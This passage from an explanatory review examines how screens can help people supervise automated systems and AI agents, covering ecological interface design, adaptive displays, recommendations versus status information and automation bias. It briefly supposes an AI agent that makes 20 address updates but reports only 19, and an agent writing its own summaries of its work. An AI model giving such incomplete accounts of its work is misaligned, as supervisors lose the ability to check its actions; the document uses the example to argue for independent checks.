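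Some people correct a machine that is more accurate than they are. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports a face-matching experiment in which the algorithm was right 95% of the time. Participants who used it did not beat that figure on average, but 15 of them (9.4% of the sample) got every answer right, and another 22 reached 97.5%. The participants who matched or beat the algorithm had averaged only 85.7% without it. They could see the faces themselves, so they did not have to rely on its answers.

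Luck may explain some of the perfect scores, because the algorithm made only two errors. Eight other participants corrected both errors and then overturned two correct decisions. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) observes that people tend to contribute their own judgement as if they were part of a team, and often give the aid too much or too little weight. It recommends pairing people with decision aids only when the two have complementary abilities.

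### Putting the system's constraints on screen

A supervisor who can open any record still needs to know which one to open. In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, two engineers who studied how operators handle complex plants, proposed a way to reveal faults that designers had not foreseen. A plant has no alarm or procedure for such faults, but they still have to obey the laws of physics. If the display shows the relationships that hold when the plant is working, an unforeseen fault will appear as a broken relationship.

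Suppose water flows into a tank at 10 litres a second and out at 7. The tank should gain 3 litres a second. If it gains only 1, then 2 litres a second are going somewhere else, or a sensor is wrong. An ecological display might show the inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line, with the slope of the line indicating how fast the level should change. The operator can see that the level is rising more slowly than the slope indicates, even though no engineer wrote a rule for detecting leaks.

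Designers decide which relationships to draw by using Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at five levels. Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. The right-hand column below applies the hierarchy to the hypothetical mail-order firm.

| Level | Cooling plant | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep vessels at a safe temperature | Return what each customer is owed |
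| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Balance of money received, kept and returned |
| Generalised function | Pumping, cooling, storing | Checking returns, paying, crediting |
| Physical function | Pump speeds and valve settings | Individual payments and credits |
| Physical form | Location and appearance of the equipment | The receipts and account pages themselves |

Conventional control screens mostly show the state of individual components. An operator diagnosing a fault also needs the upper levels, because she notices that a balance doesn't hold, then works out which function has failed, and then looks for the component responsible.

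Pawlak and Vicente tested the idea in *Inducing Effective Operator Control Through Ecological Interface Design* (1996), using a simulated plant with two heated tanks. One group had a display of the components and their settings. The other group had an ecological display, which added the flows and the balances of mass and energy. The groups performed equally well in normal operation, but the group with the ecological display detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

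Burns, Skraaning and colleagues later tested ecological displays with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (2008). The displays improved situation awareness mainly in events the plant's designers had not planned for, where Vicente and Rasmussen expected them to help. Both experiments concerned physical plants, and the operators were diagnosing equipment faults rather than judging an AI's recommendations.

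The approach would suit the lamp refund well. A display that balanced the money for each order would show 480 euros received, 480 already credited and another 480 about to go out. The supervisor would see that the firm was about to return twice what the customer had paid, even if nobody had written a rule about duplicate refunds. But the designers would have to include store credit in the balance, and they could overlook it just as the agent did. Reising and Sanderson (2004) found a similar weakness in simulated plants, where sparse instrumentation could make it harder to diagnose failures with an ecological display. Many agents also do work that involves no quantities to balance, such as writing a market report, and this kind of display would not expose a misleading paragraph there.

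### Overview first, details on demand

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who designs ways to explore large collections of data, offered a more general rule in *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He formulated it after repeatedly rediscovering the same principle across his projects.

Suppose the mail-order firm's agents paid 600 refunds yesterday. Reading every account at two minutes each would take 20 hours. The supervisor instead starts with a chart of all 600 by amount and time. She zooms in on the 90 above 200 euros, then filters for customers who received any other compensation that month, which leaves four. She reads those four accounts in eight minutes and finds the duplicate.

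Unlike the alarm engineer's filters, this one is under her control, so she can change it after a customer complains or a colleague mentions an odd case, or remove it to check what it hid. Shneiderman also wanted software to keep a history of users' steps, so that they could undo or refine them, and to let users view relationships among items. In the refund example, she could go from a payment to everything else the firm had given the same customer.

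Shneiderman was writing about people who explore data to answer their own questions. A supervisor with one minute to approve a payment may not have a question. Whether people open the details in practice is a separate matter. His rule also depends on the overview giving some reason to look closer, which six green rows do not.

### What overseers ask for

People who try the job themselves ask for much the same structure. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had grading experience. The participants had 20 minutes to check the points an AI had awarded to 82 student answers, using paper copies and a sample solution. They then designed the screen they would have liked.

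Most participants began by grading every answer again and comparing their points with the AI's. That left less than 15 seconds per answer, and all four groups found this inefficient. They preferred to focus on certain cases, such as answers with zero or full points, or students who had narrowly failed. All four designs let the overseer sort, filter or group the answers. Participants also wanted to see the steps behind a decision and the parts of an answer that had determined its grade.

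Participants discussed letting overseers choose whether to work at the level of single tests, the AI's grading policy or statistics for the whole exam. One participant expected the policy to reveal more about the AI's abilities than individual results would. That is plausible, since one mistake in a policy can affect every student. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test, to keep overseers from going back to grading everything.

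The workshops are better evidence of what overseers want than of what works. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors people caught, and nobody tested the paper mock-ups that participants made. The task also had no urgent deadline beyond the 20 minutes, unlike reviewing a payment that is about to leave the firm.

### Does raw data overwhelm people?

Supporters of filtered displays could point to these same workshops, because the participants had all the raw data and it overwhelmed them. Supporters of access reply that the problem was a lack of structure, not the amount of data. The groups asked for ways to find the answers worth reading rather than for fewer answers.

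The two-tank experiment supports this reply more directly. The ecological display contained more information than the conventional one, yet it did not hurt performance in normal operation and it helped with faults. But the tank display fitted on one screen, while an agent's records may run to hundreds of pages, and the supervisor needs time to read whatever she opens, however well it is arranged. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that better tools are necessary but consider them insufficient, because no interface by itself eliminates the fatigue of a long session of approvals.

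It also matters who organizes the information. If an agent groups its own steps and writes the headings, the supervisor again sees the work as the agent presents it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends several tools, including batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and the supervisor then sees all the changes together as a "diff", a list of what differs from before. Suppose an agent makes 20 address updates but reports 19. A diff written by the agent would probably also list 19. If the firm's software instead produces the diff by comparing the customer records before and after, it will list all 20, including the unreported update that sends a parcel to a stranger.

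## The case for displays that adapt to the situation

People who favour adaptive displays argue that a fixed screen will be wrong for either quiet or busy periods, because the time a supervisor can give each decision changes from hour to hour. On a quiet morning, the mail-order supervisor has time to read all 20 address changes before she accepts them. On the first day of a sale, requests arrive every minute and she doesn't have time to read them all.

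### Quiet hours and busy hours

Under the rule that a check is worth making when *p* × *L* > *c*, the refunds a supervisor should check depend on how busy she is. Suppose the agents get one refund in fifty wrong. When a check costs one euro of her time, she should open every refund above 50 euros. During the sale, each minute she spends on one request leaves others unread. If that raises the cost of a check to 15 euros, she should open only refunds above 750 euros. A display that always opened accounts from 50 euros upwards would show her more than she could read during the sale, while one fixed at 750 would let the 480-euro lamp refund pass on a morning when she had time to look at it.

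A busy period also changes which details matter. If the payment provider fails, the supervisor needs to know more than usual about payments and less about subscriptions, so a screen that summarises everything equally would hide some of the payment details she needs.

A supervisor can use a drill-down display to open payments and close everything else, but advocates of adaptive displays argue that she would have to do this when she had the least time. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, in 1988 called automation "clumsy" if it adds work when people are already busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of an air traffic controller who changes an airliner's runway late in its descent, so that the crew have to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes before landing.

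*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because attention slips. It suggests keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range. On a slow afternoon, an adaptive display for refunds might therefore open a random account every 15 minutes for the supervisor to check.

### The adaptive loop

*Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) compares adaptation to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to keep it near a target. The paper's proposed loop measures a person's workload and adjusts how much a robot helps. An adaptive display likewise needs something to measure, a trigger, a change to the screen and a way to return to normal.

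Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five kinds of trigger. The table applies them to the refund desk.

| Trigger | Example at the refund desk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The payment provider stops responding | Designers must foresee the event |
| Supervisor's performance | She misses three of the last four planted errors | Evidence builds up slowly |
| Supervisor's bodily state | Her pupils widen or her heart rhythm changes | The same signal can mean different things in different people |
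| Model of the supervisor | She is in her third hour, when the model predicts less checking | The model treats all supervisors alike |
| Combination | The queue is long and she has missed planted errors | Waiting for both signals can delay the change |

A trigger's speed matters a lot in an emergency. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo estimate that performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, so a five-minute crisis could be over before the display reacted. Brain and body signals respond faster, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they worked in rugged field conditions. Teo, Matthews and colleagues (2019), who built a workload model from several bodily signals, still found differences between people a major challenge. By contrast, *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance* describes such monitoring as a highly effective way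 to control the allocation of tasks, but that claim is about who does the work and doesn't extend to what a screen should show.

Designers then have to choose a threshold. If it is too low, the screen will change unnecessarily, and if it is too high, an overloaded supervisor will get no help. A single threshold also makes the display unstable. If the screen switches to short summaries whenever ten requests are waiting, the details will return when the supervisor clears one and disappear when another arrives. Designers can solve this with two thresholds, so that the summaries appear at ten requests and stay until fewer than five remain. IChemE's definition of an alarm flood also uses two thresholds, with a higher alarm rate for the start of the flood than for its end.

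Workload is harder to use than queue length for deciding when to simplify the screen, because a simpler screen itself lowers the supervisor's workload. If the software restored the details as soon as her workload fell, it would overload her again. It could avoid this by also measuring how many requests were still arriving.

Once the trigger fires, software can change the content of the screen, for example by adding yesterday's store credit to the refund row. It can change the emphasis by enlarging that row, or the level of detail by shrinking the other agents to one line each. It can also change how work is divided, for example by approving refunds below 20 euros without asking. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared complete and partial handovers of work, triggered by either performance or heart rate.

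If the display hid address changes during an outage, the supervisor still doesn't know about them when the outage ends. Besides restoring the old layout, the software would have to list what it had hidden, starting with anything she could still reverse.

### Who makes the change, and what changes

A display is adaptive if software changes it and adaptable if the supervisor does. The same distinction applies to the work itself. Software might start approving small refunds when the queue grows, which researchers call adaptive automation, or the supervisor might hand those refunds over herself. An adaptive display changes only what she sees and leaves every decision to her, whereas adaptive automation takes over some decisions or gives them back.

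Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off between adaptive systems, which start changes themselves, and adaptable systems, which leave that to the operator. An adaptive system spares the operator from deciding when to switch, but it may behave unpredictably, and skilled operators may not accept its authority. An adaptable system is more predictable, but deciding when to switch adds to the operator's workload.

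They also describe compromises in which the software asks permission before it changes anything, or announces a change and goes ahead unless the operator objects. Operators can also set the conditions before a mission, when they have time to think. Parasuraman and his co-authors cite the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for American army helicopter pilots that passed tests in simulators and in flight. At the refund desk, the supervisor could decide on Monday that during Friday's sale the screen should open accounts only for refunds above 750 euros. On Friday she would then know why smaller refunds were reduced to a single line.

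They recommend that information displays adapt to military conditions too, for example by switching between text and graphics when a soldier leaves a vehicle and uses a tablet on foot. They base this on "the empirical results discussed previously", but the adaptive systems in those results turned automated aids on and off, and none switched from text to graphics.

### Experiments on sharing the work

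*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports one of the most encouraging experiments, which gave people more work. Participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while watching an automated system that monitored the engines and sometimes failed. For the first 40 minutes, participants in all groups rarely noticed these failures.

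One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. People in a second group took it over only if they had been missing too many failures. The comparison groups left the engines to the automation throughout. When the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later account of complacency, in which people stop checking the raw information when the automation is consistently right. Doing the task by hand made participants look at the engine readings again. But monitoring improved even in the group that switched to manual control on a fixed schedule, so regular periods of manual work may be enough, without software that senses the operator's state.

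A later study, *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), gave help to people who were falling behind. In simulated reconnaissance missions of five minutes each, 16 young adults had to identify targets from a drone, choose routes for a ground robot, answer radio calls and press a key whenever an icon on the map moved. In an earlier test, 16 other people noticed 35.2% of such movements during the drone task and only 13.3% when a status bar flashed elsewhere on the screen at the same moment. An adaptive display that flashes one item could therefore make people miss another.

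In the main experiment, each person worked under three arrangements. With manual control, they did everything themselves. With fixed automation, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. With adaptive automation, the software took over at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements so far. The table shows results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which people rated over the whole mission.

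| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between fixed and adaptive automation was statistically significant for icon movements and workload but not for the situation questions. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser conclude that adaptive automation helps people more than fixed automation does.

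However, the adaptive and fixed conditions were almost identical in practice. Participants flew 64 missions with adaptive automation and did badly enough to receive the help in 60 of them. The help started at the same time as in the fixed missions and stayed on until the end. Excluding the people who had not received it did not change the results. Adaptation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap of 15 percentage points, which may have come from some other difference between the conditions or from chance in a small sample. The experiment also didn't test a return to normal, because the help never switched off.

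The comparison with manual control is more convincing, but it provides little evidence about displays. Before the software took over, participants had six seconds to identify each target. Afterwards, they still had to follow the drone's findings but no longer had to identify the targets themselves. Rearranging a screen might speed up that task, but the person would still have to do it.

*Adaptive aiding of human–robot teaming* (de Visser and Parasuraman, 2011) reports two experiments on a similar mission, with target-recognition software that could be wrong. In the first, the software's reliability was low, medium or high, and people and software together did better overall than either alone. In the second, participants worked without the software, with it always on, or with it switched on according to their workload. The adaptive version gave the lowest workload and the highest trust and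 self-confidence. The benefits that de Visser and Parasuraman claim for adaptive over fixed automation are higher trust and lower workload, neither of which guarantees that people will catch more of the software's mistakes. Greater trust in unreliable software could make them check it less.

### Pooling the studies

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual scores. The average effect was about 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for safety and 0.40 for trust, and workload improved by about 0.50. A *g* of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. Few studies could measure accidents, so "safety" mostly means situation awareness and responses to failures.

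These averages don't isolate the benefit of letting software decide when to change. Johnson also counted changes made by the user as adaptive, and some of the studies compared adaptive automation with no automation. She excluded studies that used the term for anything other than the allocation of work, so the meta-analysis does not cover studies in which only the display changed.

The paper also has serious quality problems. Johnson says she reports how much the results varied between studies, but the paper gives no such figures. It doesn't list the 35 studies, and its 22 references, which include books and reviews, can't serve as a list, so readers can't check the averages. Two studies she cites on workload are missing from the references. For a 2004 experiment on adaptive automation, she gives the title of a different paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness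 and workload*, which tested various levels of automation. Two web links carry a tag from ChatGPT, so a chatbot may have supplied some of the references.

Johnson's summaries of individual experiments are more useful. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues (2012, 2013), people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the changes themselves. Changes triggered by poor performance sometimes left people more tired and anxious than changes triggered by events. A supervisor might also feel more tired and anxious if she noticed that her screen became simpler whenever she made a mistake.

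### Experiments on what people see

An air traffic experiment comes closer to testing a change of display. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that Hilburn and colleagues (1997) gave military controllers an aid that worked out good descent paths for aircraft. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rhythms indicated lower workload when the aid appeared only in heavy traffic than when it was always available or appeared only in light traffic. This supports the claim that useful information can be a burden at the wrong time. But the aid also did part of the controllers' planning, so the experiment changed who did the work as well as what was displayed.

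*Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011) isolates the effect of the display better, because its software only directed people's attention to information. One version did this whenever the task required it, while a more selective version did so only if it estimated that the person wasn't already paying attention. The researchers expected people to perform best with the selective version, but the overall results did not confirm this. Highly competent participants in particular trusted the system more when it adapted to their needs. As in the drone experiments, people could prefer the adaptive version without performing better with it.

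Researchers have since tried to predict when the user of an AI agent will want to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* reports on 20 people who each carried out 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Half the tasks were standard, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. The 400 records, called CowCorpus, mark every step where the user took over. People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they hadn't mentioned and deal with pages the agent couldn't handle.

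The researchers trained language models to predict whether the user would intervene, based on the page, the task history and the agent's next action. Training raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B from 23.9% to 85.3%, and that of a smaller model by 63.4 percentage points. But a program that never predicted an intervention would also have scored 85.3%, because users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test.

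Training made Gemma better at telling interventions from other steps, but it also greatly raised the model's threshold for calling the user. According to the published rates, Gemma flagged 222 steps before training, including 34 of the 37 interventions. Afterwards it flagged 16 and found eight. Its sensitivity, *d′*, rose from about 0.2 to 1.0. If the designers lowered the threshold until Gemma found 31 of the 37, it would also interrupt the user unnecessarily about a hundred times, assuming its sensitivity stayed at 1.0.

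The researchers then built the smaller model into a browser agent that paused for the user only when the model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people used it and rated it on six scales, including control, effort and speed. Their average rating was 36.8% higher than the original participants' average for the earlier agent. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and they measured perceived usefulness, not how many of the agent's mistakes people caught.

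A display could use the same predictions to decide when to enlarge a row or open an account. But the models learn when people did intervene, which can differ from when they should have. If a user overlooks a wrong item in a shopping cart, the record marks that step as needing no intervention. A model trained on such records could learn not to flag the errors that supervisors tend to miss. To avoid this, someone would have to check the agent's steps independently and mark the ones where an intervention would have prevented an error.

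## Whether a display should show a recommendation, and when

The lamp refund's row ends with "recommended action: approve". The argument for deleting those words is that the supervisor would then have to work out for herself what the firm should do, and might notice the store credit in the process. On the other hand, the argument for keeping them is that the agent is usually right and she may not have time to work out every case.

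### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that a machine can do for a person into four stages. At the refund desk these would be:

1. acquiring information: the software fetches the order, the card payments and any store credit;
2. analysing it: the software compares these records and reports that the customer has had no card refund;
3. selecting an action: the software recommends approval;
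4. carrying it out: the software pays the money.

A status display covers the first two stages, and a command display adds the third.

Automation can also do more or less within a stage. When selecting an action, it might list every option, recommend one, or announce one and go ahead unless a person objects. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage, takes on a later stage or covers more stages. This definition ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and it can't rank every pair. For example, software that analyses refunds thoroughly but recommends nothing can't be ranked above or below software that analyses them superficially and then recommends an action.

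An AI agent has already completed the third stage when the supervisor sees the row. A line that reads "refund, 480 euros, pending" shows her the agent's decision even if the word "recommended" appears nowhere. To give her a real status display, the firm would have to hide the pending payment until she had decided what the customer was owed. Most experiments on this question tested aids that gave advice and left the action to a person, so the researchers could leave the advice out.

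### Status and command displays compared

In an early study, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people status information, a recommendation or both to help them identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. The aid's mistakes did more harm when they came as recommendations. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar effect with 18 people who matched weapons to targets in a military simulation. When the automation was fairly reliable, its occasional mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions than if it only organised the information. When it was less reliable, its mistakes reduced accuracy in both cases. The advantage of status information may therefore be greatest when the automation is reliable enough that people stop checking its advice.

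Advice from a computer can have a large effect on professionals too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised one group to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The advice may therefore explain about two thirds of the errors in the first group, although the checklists also differed in other ways.

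The most relevant experiment was on pilots and aircraft icing. Ice on the wings or the tailplane can make an aircraft stall, and pilots recover from the two kinds of stall in nearly opposite ways, so telling a pilot the wrong kind can be worse than saying nothing. Pilots also have trouble checking for ice themselves. Of the 386 airline pilots surveyed in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), 93% said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but the tailplane is not always visible from the cockpit.

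The same researchers describe a simulator study with 27 commercial pilots, divided at random into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The simulator moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Each display was right 70% of the time.

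Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays. They show that wrong information about the situation can also be dangerous, because a pilot who believes it may choose the wrong manoeuvre without being told to.

They also make it possible to estimate how reliable such an aid has to be. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the information is right, *G* the improvement it brings when it is right and *H* the harm it does when it is wrong, both compared with having no aid. The aid helps on balance when

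*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *H*, or equivalently *r* > *H* / (*G* + *H*).

Here *G* is about 12 percentage points and *H* about 59, so the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to avoid raising the stall rate. At 70% accuracy, it would have raised the rate from 30% to about 39%. The true threshold could be higher than 83%, because pilots would probably check a more reliable aid less.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared a status display with a command display. Both improved performance when the information was right, but with either display, performance fell below the unaided group's when it was wrong. Wrong information reduced performance more with the command display than with the status display. It also reduced performance more when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder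 conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

Sarter also co-wrote the 2002 paper, which qualifies that advice. It suggests that a command display may be better when pilots must respond at once, as in a stall, even though they will sometimes do the wrong thing. It favours the status display when they have more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall demands an immediate response, but a wrong response could also have very severe consequences, so the two criteria conflict in the paper's own example.

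### Pooling 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the more general claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. They base this claim on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote.

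Few of the 18 papers reported effect sizes in a form that the researchers could average, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and then by how well people performed. They treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, shows how far the two orders agree. It is +1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly better only with the most automated one. The automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Of the three possible pairs of systems, two are in the same order on both lists and one is tied on performance, so

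τ = (matching pairs − reversed pairs) / √(untied pairs on one list × untied pairs on the other) = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

The researchers then averaged tau across experiments for each of six measures. One of these, performance on other tasks after a failure, came from only three experiments and showed no effect. The table gives the other five.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
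|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows support the lumberjack effect. The workload result was only marginally significant, and two experiments found that more automation strongly increased workload.

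The researchers then examined six experiments in which the degree of automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action, the same difference that separates a status display from a command display. In these, the average tau for performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. They suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation, which helps when the automation fails. They therefore recommend keeping people at least partly involved in choosing actions wherever a failure would be serious.

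The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis had worked on both. The researchers also identified this boundary after seeing the full set of results.

The ranking method has other limits. Tau doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a significant difference of two percentage points counts as much as one of fifty. A small experiment that misses a real difference counts as a tie, which pulls the average towards zero. The rankings included manual work wherever an experiment tested it, so part of the +0.51 may show only that automation is better than none. All but four of the experiments used students as participants.

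In this meta-analysis, automation failure meant that the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. The measure of situation awareness combined commission errors, which critics of recommendations worry about, with omission errors and questionnaire scores. So neither the −0.34 nor the −0.90 shows that people follow wrong recommendations. The direct comparisons of status and command displays are better evidence for that, though there are few of them.

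### Whether the effect holds for experts

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by Jamieson and Skraaning, tested the lumberjack effect, a trade-off between routine performance and performance after failures, in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator. Expert operators carried out realistic control tasks, and the trade-off did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulation and measures did not properly test the effect. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms point by point and kept their conclusion.

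Their disagreement is partly about what experiments can establish. Jamieson and Skraaning argue, in a response to another critic (Kaber), that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If they are right, an average from 18 mostly simple tasks would be a poor guide to a control room, but it would also be hard to generalise from one nuclear simulator to an AI agent's supervisor.

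Neither side's evidence settles whether experts are safer with a status display. The nuclear experiment tested the degree of automation in general, so a lack of effect there does not mean that a wrong recommendation is harmless. The icing study tested recommendations on professionals, but only nine pilots used each display.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Designers can also delay a recommendation instead of removing it. In a view-first design, the supervisor decides what she would do before she sees the recommendation, and may then change her mind. Her first answer can't copy the agent's, so she has to look at the case herself.

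*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. Each question showed a picture of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the questions the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing something else.

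Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, in one of two designs. The other three designs were cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions. One required an initial answer before showing the suggestion, one made people wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

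The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the other two, given that the AI was right three quarters of the time.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Accuracy rose 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and apparently fell about five points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than those who never saw its suggestions.

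These figures are averages for all three forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. It also doesn't show that the view-first design would have reduced over-reliance by itself. For the complete answer, which included the replacement, the forcing designs helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants tended to be worse at resisting wrong suggestions with the designs they liked and trusted more, so a firm that chooses its screens by user satisfaction could pick the wrong one.

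A later experiment on doctors was less encouraging. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on AI governance, describes a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The study had 48 physicians classify heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched what the physicians heard and saw.

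The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. According to Neely, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block they did worse, with 52% right compared with 65%.

The AI was always wrong in that block, so every right answer contradicted it. Physicians in both groups therefore rejected its advice more than half the time, but not reliably. The 13-percentage-point gap between the groups may be partly due to chance. Neely gives no margin of error for it, and if the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 physicians.

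### Why the two experiments differ

Neither experiment found that forming a view before seeing the advice made people more accurate overall. The results conflict only on whether it helps people resist wrong advice, and that difference could have several causes.

The quality of the person's first judgement may matter most, because a view-first design can protect a good judgement but can't supply one. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistake was easy to see. If it had missed the rice, the rice was still in the picture, and people without the AI found the right ingredient about half the time. In the last heart-sound block, though, mismatched cues may have misled the physicians before they saw the AI's answer.

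The effect of the advice also depends on which first answers the AI contradicts. If there are only two possible answers and the AI is always wrong, it contradicts physicians only when they are right, so anyone who switches to its answer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When an AI is right three quarters of the time, some switches turn wrong answers into right ones.

Experience with the AI could matter too. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes were mixed in throughout, whereas the physicians first worked with an AI that was right 90% of the time. A physician who forms a view and then repeatedly sees the AI confirm it may come to trust the AI more than one who only reads its answers. This could explain why the view-first group did worse later, but it is speculation.

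Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow a machine's recommendation without looking at the contradicting evidence, and strong when they look at that evidence and follow the recommendation anyway. Asking people for their own view before showing the recommendation addresses only the weak form, because someone who has reached the right answer can still give it up when the recommendation differs.

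If the refund desk's screen showed only card payments, the supervisor's initial judgment would repeat the agent's mistake, and seeing the same answer from the agent would probably make her more confident in it. Making that judgment also means redoing the agent's work, so this design would be practical only for large payments or a random sample.

### What it costs to withhold good advice

A display without recommendations keeps people from following wrong ones but also deprives them of right ones. In the meal experiment, people with no AI found the right ingredient in about 40% of the questions where its suggestion would have been right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. By the earlier rule, with *G* at about 32 percentage points and *H* at 41, showing suggestions at once was worthwhile if the AI was right more than about 56% of the time. People with a status display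 would probably have missed fewer of these right ingredients than people with no AI, because the display could still have listed the ingredients that the AI recognised.

Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on more than its reliability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite an earlier estimate that aids can become worse than none when they are right less than 70 to 75% of the time. But the break-even point was about 56% for the meals and 83% for the iced aircraft. In the icing study, wrong information did far more harm than right information did good, while for the meals the difference was small.

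The loss also depends on how hard the task is. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students classify shapes as closer to a circle or an ellipse, with and without an aid that recommended an answer. One version of the aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%. The aids helped with the difficult shapes, but the students processed the information no more efficiently with correct suggestions than without them. They responded no faster with the reliable aid than alone, and significantly slower with the unreliable one. Adding recommendations may therefore not save supervisors time, at least where the decision takes only a second or two.

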